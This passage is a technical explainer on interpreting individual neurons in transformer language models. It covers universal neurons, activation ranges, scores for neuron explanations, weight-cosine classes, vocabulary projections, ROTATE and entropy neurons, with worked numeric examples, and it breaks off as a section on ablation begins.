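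Skew and kurtosis are more useful when the pre-activation varies continuously. For example, two neurons might each have a pre-activation above zero on 1% of tokens. The first neuron's pre-activations follow a Gaussian distribution with a negative mean, so the tokens above zero are the upper end of a smooth spread. The second neuron's pre-activations are close to −1 on most tokens and jump to 5 on a few. The two neurons have the same activation frequency, but only the second has high skew and kurtosis.

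Neither statistic identifies the feature. A polysemantic neuron that responds strongly to two unrelated rare things would have high skew and kurtosis too.

### Universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, provide the main test of whether these statistics mark a distinct kind of neuron. They compared five GPT-2 medium models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They call a neuron universal if it has a close counterpart in the other models, and they expected universal neurons to be more likely to be monosemantic.

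The study ran all five models on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, it correlated the neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the other four models, and kept the highest correlation for each of the four. Each of these model-to-model comparisons covered nearly 10 billion pairs of neurons.

The highest of 98,304 correlations can be fairly large even if the neuron has no real counterpart, so the researchers needed a baseline. They replaced the activations in each layer of the other model with random mixtures of those activations, which is roughly a rotation, and found the best match among the mixtures. If a neuron matches a random mixture as well as it matches any real neuron, there is nothing special about the match. The excess correlation is

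excess = average over the other four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture)

For example, if a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.80 among real neurons and 0.25 among mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.55. If the mixtures averaged 0.45 instead, the excess would be 0.35.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that there is no principled threshold. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons met this threshold, or about 1.3%. (The paper gives 1.23%, which doesn't match its own count.) The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Matches were easier to find because the compared models had the same architecture and training data. Models that differ in either would probably share fewer neurons.

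Universal neurons differed from other neurons in the same layer in several ways:

- Their weights were larger overall.
- They had strongly negative biases, low average pre-activations and low activation frequencies.
- Their pre-activations had high skew and kurtosis.

The other neurons usually had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a Gaussian distribution.

Training penalised the large weights, so they probably reduce the model's error enough to outweigh the penalty. Making the bias more negative lowers the average and frequency, so these three measurements are less independent than they look. But changing the bias doesn't affect the skew or kurtosis of the pre-activation, so those do add information.

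These results show an association with universality, but the association isn't strong enough to identify universal neurons. Suppose 90% of the universal neurons were among the tenth of neurons with the highest kurtosis. About 1,128 of the 9,830 neurons in that tenth would then be universal, and nearly nine in ten would not.

Universality doesn't prove that a neuron has a useful role. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. One possible explanation they give is that some duplicates were useful earlier in training but no longer are.

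To find out what universal neurons respond to, the researchers tested several hundred yes-or-no properties of tokens, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each property, they measured how much of the variance in a neuron's activations it explained:

variance explained = 1 − [(1 − β)·V₀ + β·V₁] / V

Here β is the share of tokens with the property, V₁ and V₀ are the variances of the activations on tokens with and without it, and V is the overall variance. If 10% of tokens have the property, V₁ = 2, V₀ = 1 and V = 4, the property explains 1 − 1.1/4, or about 73%, of the variance.

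The most common kind of universal neuron responds to a particular word or part of a word, and most of these neurons are in the first two layers. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet, the previous token, the position in the text, grammatical features such as plurals, or topics such as places in Canada. This supports the idea that universal neurons are often monosemantic, although the classification relied partly on the researchers' judgment and didn't cover every neuron.

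Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated part of the study on five GPT-2 small models from the same series, using only 5 million tokens. They measured the models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training and found that 4.7%, 5.6% and 5.7% of neurons were universal. These shares aren't directly comparable with the original 4.2%, because they applied the threshold to each pair of models instead of to the average over four. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next measurement.

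They didn't retest skew or kurtosis. They did report that removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions much more than removing all the others, which would be better evidence of a role. But the others make up about 94% of the neurons, and it is hard to believe a model could lose them all with little effect. The paper doesn't describe this comparison clearly enough to rely on.

### Different concepts at different activation levels

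Skew and kurtosis can single out neurons with rare, extreme values, but they can miss neurons that respond to several concepts at different levels. For example, the neuron mentioned earlier usually has values near 1 for one concept and near 3 for another. If the concepts are equally common and the values for each have a standard deviation of 0.5, the neuron's values overall have a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 1.7, so neither statistic would flag it as a detector.

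For such neurons, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* proposes assigning each concept to a range of the neuron's values instead of to the whole neuron. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, it uses "neuron" for one number in a layer's output vector. For each concept, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's values on texts labeled with that concept. The concept's range is the mean plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. If the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.4, for example, the range is 2 to 4.

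To test the ranges, the researchers tried to stop models from recognising one news topic without affecting the others. They chose the neurons with the highest activations for the topic and set them to zero, either on every text or only when their values fell within the topic's range. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost:

| Model | Values set to zero | Loss on the chosen topic | Loss on other topics |
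|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All | 87 | 16 |
| GPT-2 | Only those in range | 85 | 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | All | 93 | 66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Only those in range | 94 | 48 |

Using ranges did about as much damage to the chosen topic and less to the others, so the level of a neuron's activation carries information about the concept. But Llama still lost almost half its accuracy on the other topics. We would expect less damage if the ranges barely overlapped, although setting so many values to zero may also disrupt the model in other ways.

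Judging by the texts, the concepts seem to blend into one another. For one Llama neuron, stories about computer chips produced values near the middle of its technology range. Stories near the top of that range mixed technology with business, and stories near the bottom mixed it with sport and world news.

Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which can predict weak activations as well as strong ones without dividing activations into ranges. Their description of the snow-and-dogs neuron begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled.

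### Checking the score of an explanation

Researchers often summarise what a neuron responds to in a short label, such as "pets", and then score how well the label fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 of these scores and found that most can fail to detect a bad label.

One example is a neuron that activates only on pets, tested on six images that show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label, and precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

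| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish the correct label, "pet", from "animal", which is too general, and precision can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too specific. Only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than all the other labels. Researchers who check a label only against a neuron's strongest examples are measuring recall, so they can't tell when the label is too general.

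Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two kinds of error into sanity checks. Starting from a correct label, they randomly removed it from half the examples that had it, which makes it too specific. Separately, they added it to random examples until twice as many had it, which makes it too general. A reliable score should fall in both cases. The table shows how often some of the scores fell for real neurons:

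| Score | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% |
| Correlation on strongest and random examples | 88% | 60% |

To pass, a score had to fall more than 90% of the time in both checks, for real neurons and for simulated ones that matched their labels perfectly. Five of the 18 passed: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

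Most of the failures occur because many neurons rarely activate. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 10 of 100,000 examples and 0 on the rest, and a label fits exactly those 10. Adding the label to 10 wrong examples reduces accuracy only from 100% to 99.99%, because nearly all examples still have no label and an activation of 0, but it reduces IoU from 1 to 0.5.

The difference in average activation between examples with and without the label is instead poor at detecting missing labels. If we remove the label from five of the 10 correct examples, the average is still 1 for examples with the label and rises only to 0.00005 for those without, so the difference barely changes.

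Correlation passes the test of detecting labels that are too general when researchers sample examples evenly, but fails when half the sample consists of the neuron's strongest examples. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the second case with 25 examples from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. If a label fits exactly the top 0.2% and we also apply it to an equal number of wrong examples, there is a 95% chance that the 25 random examples include none of the wrong ones, in which case the sample contains no evidence that the label is too general.

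In 2023, OpenAI researchers used this kind of sampling to score GPT-4's explanations of neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used interventions to test explanations by GPT-4. On most tasks, the neurons that the explanations pointed to affected the model's behaviour about as much as randomly chosen ones did.

A score can pass both checks and still be unreliable, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons with known correct labels, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, compared with 0.67 for recall and 0.66 for correlation computed on the strongest and random examples. But training assigns each final-layer neuron a single class, so these neurons are easier to label than polysemantic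 ones in earlier layers.

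## Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

A neuron's strongest examples and labels describe what activates it but not what it does once active. A transformer neuron takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output to the same stream, so its reading weights and output weights are directions in the same space. We can therefore compare them without running any text through the model.

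### The cosine between two weight vectors

The standard comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(w_in, w_out) = (w_in · w_out) / (|w_in| × |w_out|)

Here |w| is the length of the vector w. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Doubling w_in and halving w_out doesn't change the cosine, so it avoids the scaling problem that makes activation sizes hard to interpret.

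Suppose w_in is (1, 0) and w_out is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. When the stream points along the first axis, the neuron adds to that direction, but it adds more along the second axis. Only 36% of its output's squared length lies along the direction it reads.

We can judge whether a cosine is large by comparing it with the cosines that random vectors produce. The squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so with d entries they average 1/d. The cosine between a fixed vector and a random one behaves like a single entry of a random vector of length 1, so it varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d. That is 0.031 for GPT-2 medium, whose stream has 1,024 entries, and 0.016 for OLMo-7B, whose stream has 4,096. A cosine of 0.1 in OLMo-7B is therefore more than six standard deviations from 0, even though only 1% of the output's squared length lies along the reading direction.

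This baseline assumes that all directions are equally likely, which may not be true of trained weights. If every vector in a layer leans towards one common direction, the reading weights of one neuron and the output weights of an unrelated neuron will have a cosine above zero. A stricter baseline would compare each neuron's reading weights with the output weights of other neurons in its layer.

In GPT-2 and Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosine rarely went beyond about 0.8 in either direction. It was also closely related to how often a neuron fired. Almost all neurons that fired very often had output weights nearly opposite to their input weights, and most of these were in the first quarter of the network. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results they don't fully understand.

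One possible explanation is that a neuron that is almost always active barely uses its nonlinearity. For example, if we ignore normalisation, a ReLU neuron with no bias, reading weights of (1, 0) and output weights of (−0.5, 0) turns a stream of (4, 1) into (2, 1) and a stream of (6, 1) into (3, 1). As long as the first entry is positive, the neuron halves it.

### Six classes of gated neurons

A gated neuron has three weight vectors and therefore three cosines. Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons by two of them, treating a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is beyond 0.5 or −0.5:

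| cos(w_in, w_out) | w_gate aligned with w_out | w_gate not aligned with w_out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| In between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

"Aligned" covers both large positive and large negative cosines. Flipping the signs of w_in and w_out together leaves the neuron's effect unchanged but reverses the sign of cos(w_gate, w_out), so that sign is not meaningful by itself. The two cosines that involve w_out limit the values that the third, between the reading vectors w_gate and w_in, can take.

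Suppose the stream is (2, 1, 1), and leave out normalisation again. Three simple neurons would change it as follows:

| Class | w_gate | w_in | w_out | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | (2.88, 1, 1) |
| Depletion | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (−0.25, 0, 0) | (1.12, 1, 1) |
| Orthogonal output | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.25) | (2, 1, 1.44) |

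In the enrichment neuron, both readings are 2. Swish(2) is 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × 2 = 3.52, and the neuron adds a quarter of that to the first entry. The depletion neuron has the same activation but subtracts that amount instead. The orthogonal output neuron combines two readings and writes the result in a third direction.

A conditional enrichment neuron might have a w_gate of (1, 0, 0), a w_in of (0, 1, 0) and a w_out of (0, 0.25, 0). It changes the stream from (2, 1, 1) to (2, 1.44, 1), and from (2, −1, 1) to (2, −1.44, 1). When the gate is open, it strengthens the second entry, whether positive or negative. When the gate reading is 0, it does nothing. A conditional depletion neuron weakens the second entry when the gate is open.

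In a proportional change neuron, w_gate and w_out share a direction, and the reading along w_in determines how much the neuron adds or subtracts. For example, if w_gate is (1, 0, 0), w_in is (0, 1, 0) and w_out is (0.25, 0, 0), the neuron changes a first entry of 2 to 2.44 when the second entry is 1, and to 1.56 when the second entry is −1.

These names describe what happens when the gate is open. If the first entry of the stream is −1, both readings of the enrichment neuron are −1. Swish(−1) is −0.27, so the activation is 0.27. The first entry then moves from −1 to −0.93, so the neuron has weakened the direction it read.

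### Results on 12 models

Gerstner and Schütze applied this classification to 12 models with gated neurons, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The models range from half a billion to 9 billion parameters. Computing the cosines took less than a minute per model.

In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons write along a direction they read, meaning they belong to a class other than orthogonal output. The share rises to 50% in layers 7 to 11. Across all layers, more than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons, so this class makes up at least a fifth of the model's neurons.

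Fewer neurons in the last layers write along a direction they read, and those that do are often proportional change or depletion neurons. In all 12 models, the median of cos(w_in, w_out) is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end.

The shares vary between models. Here is the breakdown for all 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B:

| Class | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 54.6% |
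| Conditional enrichment | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | 0.1% |

In this model, 45% of neurons write along a direction they read, compared with 25% in Llama-3.2-3B.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons add related information to a concept the model has just recognised, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland". Other researchers had already identified this kind of enrichment as one of the first steps when a model recalls a fact. The neurons' cosines are usually well below 1, which fits the suggestion because the output can then include something new. Gerstner and Schütze also suggest that depletion neurons in the last layers remove information the model no longer needs for predicting the next token. They haven't tested either suggestion by removing the neurons.

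The pattern across layers may not extend to older models. In GPT-2, whose neurons are not gated, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons with opposite input and output weights mostly in early layers. Some of the token-detecting neurons that Voita and colleagues found in OPT's early layers also make the model less likely to predict the tokens they detect. Gating could explain the difference, but the newer models also differ from GPT-2 and OPT in other ways.

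### Double checking

In most of the gated neurons that Gerstner and Schütze studied, the two reading vectors are nearly perpendicular. Both vectors can still respond to the same concept, so the angle alone doesn't show that the neuron combines two unrelated concepts.

Suppose w_gate is (1, 0), w_in is (0, 1), and a concept has the direction (1, 1). The cosine between the two reading vectors is 0, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. When the concept is present, both readings are positive. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking.

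Having two different reading vectors makes a neuron more selective. If both were (1, 0), the neuron would activate strongly for any stream with a large positive first entry, which is possible in half of the plane. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), both entries have to be positive for a strong activation, which leaves a quarter of the plane. In a SwiGLU neuron, two negative readings also give a positive activation, but a much weaker one. With these two vectors, the activation is 3.52 when the stream is (2, 2) and 0.48 when it is (−2, −2).

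One neuron in OLMo-7B shows the effect clearly. Its two reading vectors have a cosine of only −0.03, but both respond when the model is predicting a word for a place, such as "here" or "therein". The neuron then makes "there" more likely. Gerstner and Schütze describe two more of their main examples as double checking, but the reading vectors in those neurons are far from orthogonal, with cosines of about 0.5.

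### What the cutoff hides

The reported shares depend on the choice of 0.5 as the cutoff. In OLMo-7B, 0.5 is 32 times the standard deviation we would expect by chance. A neuron with a cosine of 0.4 counts as having orthogonal output even though its output is clearly related to what it reads.

Gerstner and Schütze plotted the cosines and found no cluster around zero, where truly orthogonal neurons would lie. Many of the neurons they had labelled orthogonal belonged to clusters centred above or below zero. We should therefore treat the 25% for Llama-3.2-3B as the share of neurons with a strong relationship between what they read and what they write, and a lower cutoff would give a higher share.

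Their six main examples all come from OLMo-7B, and the classification of two of them also depends on the cutoff. The enrichment example promotes the word "review" when the stream already points towards it. Its gate and output weights have a cosine of 0.505, so a cutoff of 0.51 would have made it a conditional enrichment neuron. The conditional depletion example promotes "these" in contexts where "these days" would fit. The cosine between its gate and output weights is −0.499, just short of the cutoff for a depletion neuron.

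Gerstner and Schütze selected these six examples only from neurons with a clear effect on particular tokens, choosing the clearest in each class. All six are in the last layers. The interpretations may not carry over to polysemantic neurons or to earlier layers.

Even a neuron with strongly opposed weights can do the opposite of what its class suggests. The depletion example has a cosine of −0.85 between w_in and w_out, and subtracting its output weights promotes the word "again". After the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate reading is slightly negative and the other reading is positive, so the activation is negative and the neuron makes "again" more likely instead of less.

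### Translating output weights into tokens

Comparing directions doesn't tell us what they mean. We can roughly interpret a neuron's output weights by multiplying them by the model's output matrix, as if they were the final residual stream. The result, called a vocabulary projection, lists how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score per unit of activation.

Suppose the stream has two entries and the vocabulary has four tokens:

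| Token | Row of the output matrix | Score for w_out = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 1985 | (1.8, 0.2) | 1.8 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 0 |
| the | (−0.1, −0.5) | −0.1 |

This neuron promotes years. If we ignore normalisation, an activation of 3 adds 6 to the score for "1970" and 5.4 to the score for "1985".

A vocabulary projection requires only one matrix multiplication and no text, but it leaves out everything between the neuron and the output matrix. That matters little in the last layer, but a neuron in an early layer may have most of its effect through later layers that read its output.

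### Prediction and suppression neurons

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues summarised each neuron's scores by their variance, skew and kurtosis. These statistics described a neuron's pre-activations across a text earlier, but here they describe the scores of all tokens for a single weight vector.

The following cases use a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens:

| Scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
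|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for 100 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.002 | 22 | 498 |
| −1 for 100 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.002 | −22 | 498 |
| 1 for half the tokens, −1 for the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gurnee and colleagues call neurons of the first kind prediction neurons. They have high kurtosis and positive skew because they promote a small set of tokens and have little effect on most others. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew. Partition neurons have high variance because they raise the scores of one large group of tokens and lower those of another.

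In GPT-2 medium, one prediction neuron raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening bracket, and a partition neuron separates tokens that begin with a space from those that don't. Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but near the end suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern across layers in all five versions of GPT-2 medium and largely the same pattern in five Pythia models.

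Suppression neurons show why we need to examine both what activates a neuron and how its output affects the model's prediction. They activate far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that suppresses years makes the model less likely to predict a year, but it is most active just before one. Someone who looked only at its activations could easily conclude that it promotes years. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain. The same model has several prediction and suppression neurons for years, so together they may produce a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them could.

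Gated neurons are harder to categorize this way because their activations can be negative. A negative activation reverses the sign of every score, so the same output weights can promote a set of tokens in one text and suppress it in another. To separate prediction from suppression in OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze guessed the activation's usual sign from the cosine between the two reading vectors, though they say this isn't very reliable.

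With a very high kurtosis threshold, there are 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons. Together with partition neurons and two rarer types, these make up less than 1% of the model's neurons, whereas the six classes cover every neuron. The two schemes also give different information. About 63% of the prediction neurons have orthogonal output, so even when a neuron promotes a clear set of tokens, we can't tell from that whether it was already reading the direction it writes.

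### ROTATE

A polysemantic neuron's vocabulary projection mixes the tokens for all its concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, which tries to separate the tokens by concept. The method splits a weight vector into several directions, called vocabulary channels, by looking for directions whose token scores have high kurtosis.

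They take high kurtosis as a sign of a single concept because a direction that stands for one concept should strongly affect a few related tokens and barely affect the rest. They tested this on neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. But the test is partly circular, because these neurons were already known for having coherent vocabulary projections.

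Tracking vocabulary kurtosis through training gives better evidence that it reflects learning. In a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, the kurtosis started at the level of a Gaussian distribution, when the weights were random, and rose sharply early in training, most strongly in the middle and final layers. This comparison between random and trained weights shows that training produces high vocabulary kurtosis, but not that each high-kurtosis direction stands for a single concept.

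For a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a vector v of the same length that minimises

loss = −λ · log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The kurtosis here has 3 subtracted, so a Gaussian distribution gives 0. The first term rewards high kurtosis, the rest penalises v for moving away from w, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. Without the penalty, the search could end at any high-kurtosis direction, including one unrelated to the neuron.

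If λ is 0.3 and w has a kurtosis of 9, the loss at w is −0.3 × log(10), or −0.69. A direction with a kurtosis of 99 and a cosine of 0.8 with w has a lower loss, −1.38 + 0.2 = −1.18. With the same kurtosis but a cosine of 0.1, the loss is −1.38 + 0.9 = −0.48, which is higher than the loss at w.

Repeating the search from new starting points usually finds the same direction, so after finding a channel, ROTATE ignores the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, up to 50 times for each weight vector. It also ignores some tokens that the model rarely saw in training, because their unusual vectors would otherwise skew the search.

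### How well the channels describe a neuron

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 random neurons from each of four layers, two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Gemma-2-2B-it. They chose layers where weights are easier to interpret as tokens. ROTATE finds channels without data, but describing them requires data because a language model wrote each description using the channel's top 50 tokens and the texts that activated it most.

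The faithfulness score is the share of channels whose descriptions correctly indicate what activates the neuron. For each channel, a language model wrote 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 that didn't, and the channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more. To measure completeness, the researchers took texts that strongly activated the neuron and found the channel that best matched each one. A language model then had to pick that channel's description from among five, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

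For comparison, they took the 15 directions from a sparse autoencoder that were closest to the neuron's weights and had them described in the same way:

| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, autoencoder | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
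| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

ROTATE did better in every comparison. Using existing public descriptions of the autoencoder directions raised their completeness to between 0.41 and 0.49, still below ROTATE's. But the autoencoders were trained to decompose the residual stream, not the weights of individual neurons, so the comparison doesn't show that ROTATE is better at the task they were built for. ROTATE also had up to 50 channels to match to each text, compared with 15 directions for the autoencoders, which may have made a good match more likely.

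The absolute scores are more modest. In Gemma, more than half of the channels failed the faithfulness test. Random channels passed it 17% to 25% of the time, so some of the other channels' passes were probably luck too.

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single channels from the gate weights. Removing a channel brought the neuron's activation close to zero on texts that matched it and left the activation almost unchanged on other texts. This result is partly due to arithmetic. If a channel v has length 1, removing it from the gate weights w changes w · x, the neuron's dot product with a stream x, by (w · v)(v · x). They matched each text to the channel with the largest v · x, so removing that channel would tend to have the largest effect whether or not it stood for a meaningful concept.

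For 20 neurons in Gemma, each channel's top 50 tokens were looked up in the neuron's original vocabulary projection, where their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. The paper concludes that the channels reveal tokens that the ordinary projection would never show. However, tokens picked at random would have a median rank of about 128,000. The original weights may promote some of the channels' tokens and suppress others, which would also put the median near the middle. If not, the weights have little effect on the tokens that are supposed to characterise their parts. The ranks alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so the evidence for the channels has to come from the tests with text.

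### Entropy neurons

ROTATE can find only what shows up in the vocabulary projection, as Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge. Some neurons strongly affect a model's predictions even though their vocabulary projection is nearly flat.

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that had some of the largest weights in the model but the smallest variance in its token scores. Weights that large probably had some benefit, yet the neuron seemed to barely affect the scores. When the researchers raised its activation, the order of the tokens stayed mostly the same, but the model became less certain. They called it an entropy neuron because entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens.

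Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how this works in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. Before multiplying the final stream by the output matrix, the model normalises it by dividing it by a measure of its overall size. A neuron can add a large amount in a direction that has no direct effect on the scores when multiplied by the output matrix. This makes the stream larger, so the normalisation shrinks everything else in it.

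For example, suppose the stream has three entries, and the model divides them by the square root of their average square. The output matrix then multiplies the first entry by 4 to get the score for "cat" and the second by 4 to get the score for "dog". It ignores the third. If the stream starts as (2, 1, 1) and a neuron adds 4 to the third entry, the scores change as follows:

| Stream | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Probability of "cat" |
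|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 5.66 | 2.83 | 94% |
| (2, 1, 5) | 2.53 | 1.26 | 78% |

"Cat" is still the most likely token, but the model assigns it a much lower probability. The neuron's output weights are (0, 0, 1), so its vocabulary projection is 0 for both tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-2 small has directions like the third entry in this example. Of the 768 dimensions in its residual stream, about a dozen have almost no effect on the token scores, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions.

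To confirm the mechanism, they measured each neuron's total effect by replacing its activation with its average and recording the change in the model's loss. They measured its direct effect by repeating the test with the size used for normalisation held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two effects barely differed. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of it. If the total effect were 0.010 and the direct effect 0.002, for instance, 80% of the neuron's effect would come through normalisation.

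They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found only two, both conditional depletion neurons in the last layer. When neurons are classified by the cosine between their reading and output weights, these two fall in the same class as more than 12,000 others.

Entropy neurons seem to limit a model's losses by making its predictions less confident. One in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Its effect is strongest on repeated text, where the model becomes very confident because it can copy earlier text. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model 100-token passages twice in a row. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its average level in the first copy, the entropy of the predictions in the second copy fell by up to 70%.

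They also discovered token frequency neurons, which change each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. A vocabulary projection captures this effect, but it would be hard to recognise from a list of top tokens. One such neuron in Pythia-410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones, so its top tokens might have nothing in common except being rare. To recognise it, we would have to compare its scores with token frequencies across the whole vocabulary.

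A vocabulary projection can also miss neurons that act on attention heads. Heads in GPT-2 medium often direct all their attention to the marker at the beginning of the text. In the median head, this marker contributes a vector about 19 times smaller than other tokens do, so a head that attends only to the marker has almost no effect. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that weakens a head in layer 5 by making it attend more to the marker. The projection misses this effect because it depends on how the head reads the stream, and the output matrix contains no information about how heads do this.

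### Descriptions from inputs, outputs or both

Most automated descriptions of neurons rely on the texts that activate them. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested whether such descriptions also explain what the neurons do. They compared three sources of evidence:

- the texts that activate the neuron most strongly,
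- the top and bottom tokens in its vocabulary projection,
- the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers set its activation to a high value.

A language model turned each kind of evidence into a short description. For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first group produced a higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplified the neuron while its model wrote text, then did the same with each of two other neurons. The description passed if a judge matched it to the texts written with the original neuron amplified. An uninformative description would pass the input test about half the time and the output test about a third of the time.

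These are the results of the input test for 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Evidence behind the description | Passed the input test |
|---|---|
| Strongest texts | 85.6% |
| Strongest texts, best of several descriptions | 89.8% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% |
| Tokens that change under amplification | 74% |

Vocabulary projections did better than chance even though they contain no information about what activates the neuron. We would expect this if many neurons write something related to what they read, as the cosines suggest.

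On the output test, the order reversed, and descriptions based on outputs did better than those based on activating texts. The gaps on the two tests reached 15 to 30 percentage points in some comparisons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same reversal for directions from sparse autoencoders in Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and GPT-2 small. These directions made up most of their sample.

Combining all three sources gave better descriptions on both tests than any single source, with gains of 6% to 10% over the next best source in Gemma-2. The only exception was the method that chose the best of several descriptions, which scored slightly higher on the input test. This is expected, because its selection step favours descriptions that predict activations.

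Describing inputs and outputs together can also reveal a function that neither shows alone. One direction responded mainly to sentences about business and competition, and its output promoted words about war. Together, these findings suggest that the direction helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate apparently dead units. Some autoencoder directions in Gemma-2 had no known activating texts, so nobody could describe them from their inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the vocabulary projections to guess what would activate them, and found texts that did.

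The output test sets a neuron's activation to a high positive value, so it shows only what the neuron promotes when it adds its output weights. A gated neuron may often have a negative activation and subtract them instead. Avrahamy and colleagues therefore write separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. One neuron in Gemma-2-2B-it has positive activations on text about negative and positive quantities, such as comparisons in computer code, and then promotes words like "negative". It has negative activations on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817", and then promotes words like "until" and "wait".

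The researchers compared ROTATE's descriptions of 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with descriptions based on both activating texts and vocabulary projections. A language model judged which description better explained why a given text activated the neuron. The two kinds were nearly tied on the 100 texts with the strongest activations. ROTATE's descriptions were preferred more clearly on the next 400, where the strongest examples are a poorer guide. The judge saw only activating texts, so the comparison tested how well the descriptions covered each neuron's inputs, not its effect on the model's output.

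## What changes when a neuron is removed

Researchers use ablation to find out whether the rest of the network depends on a neuron. A description of the neuron's inputs and outputs doesn't show this.

### Choosing the replacement value

Researchers usually replace the neuron's activation with zero, its average activation, or its activation on a different, randomly chosen example.

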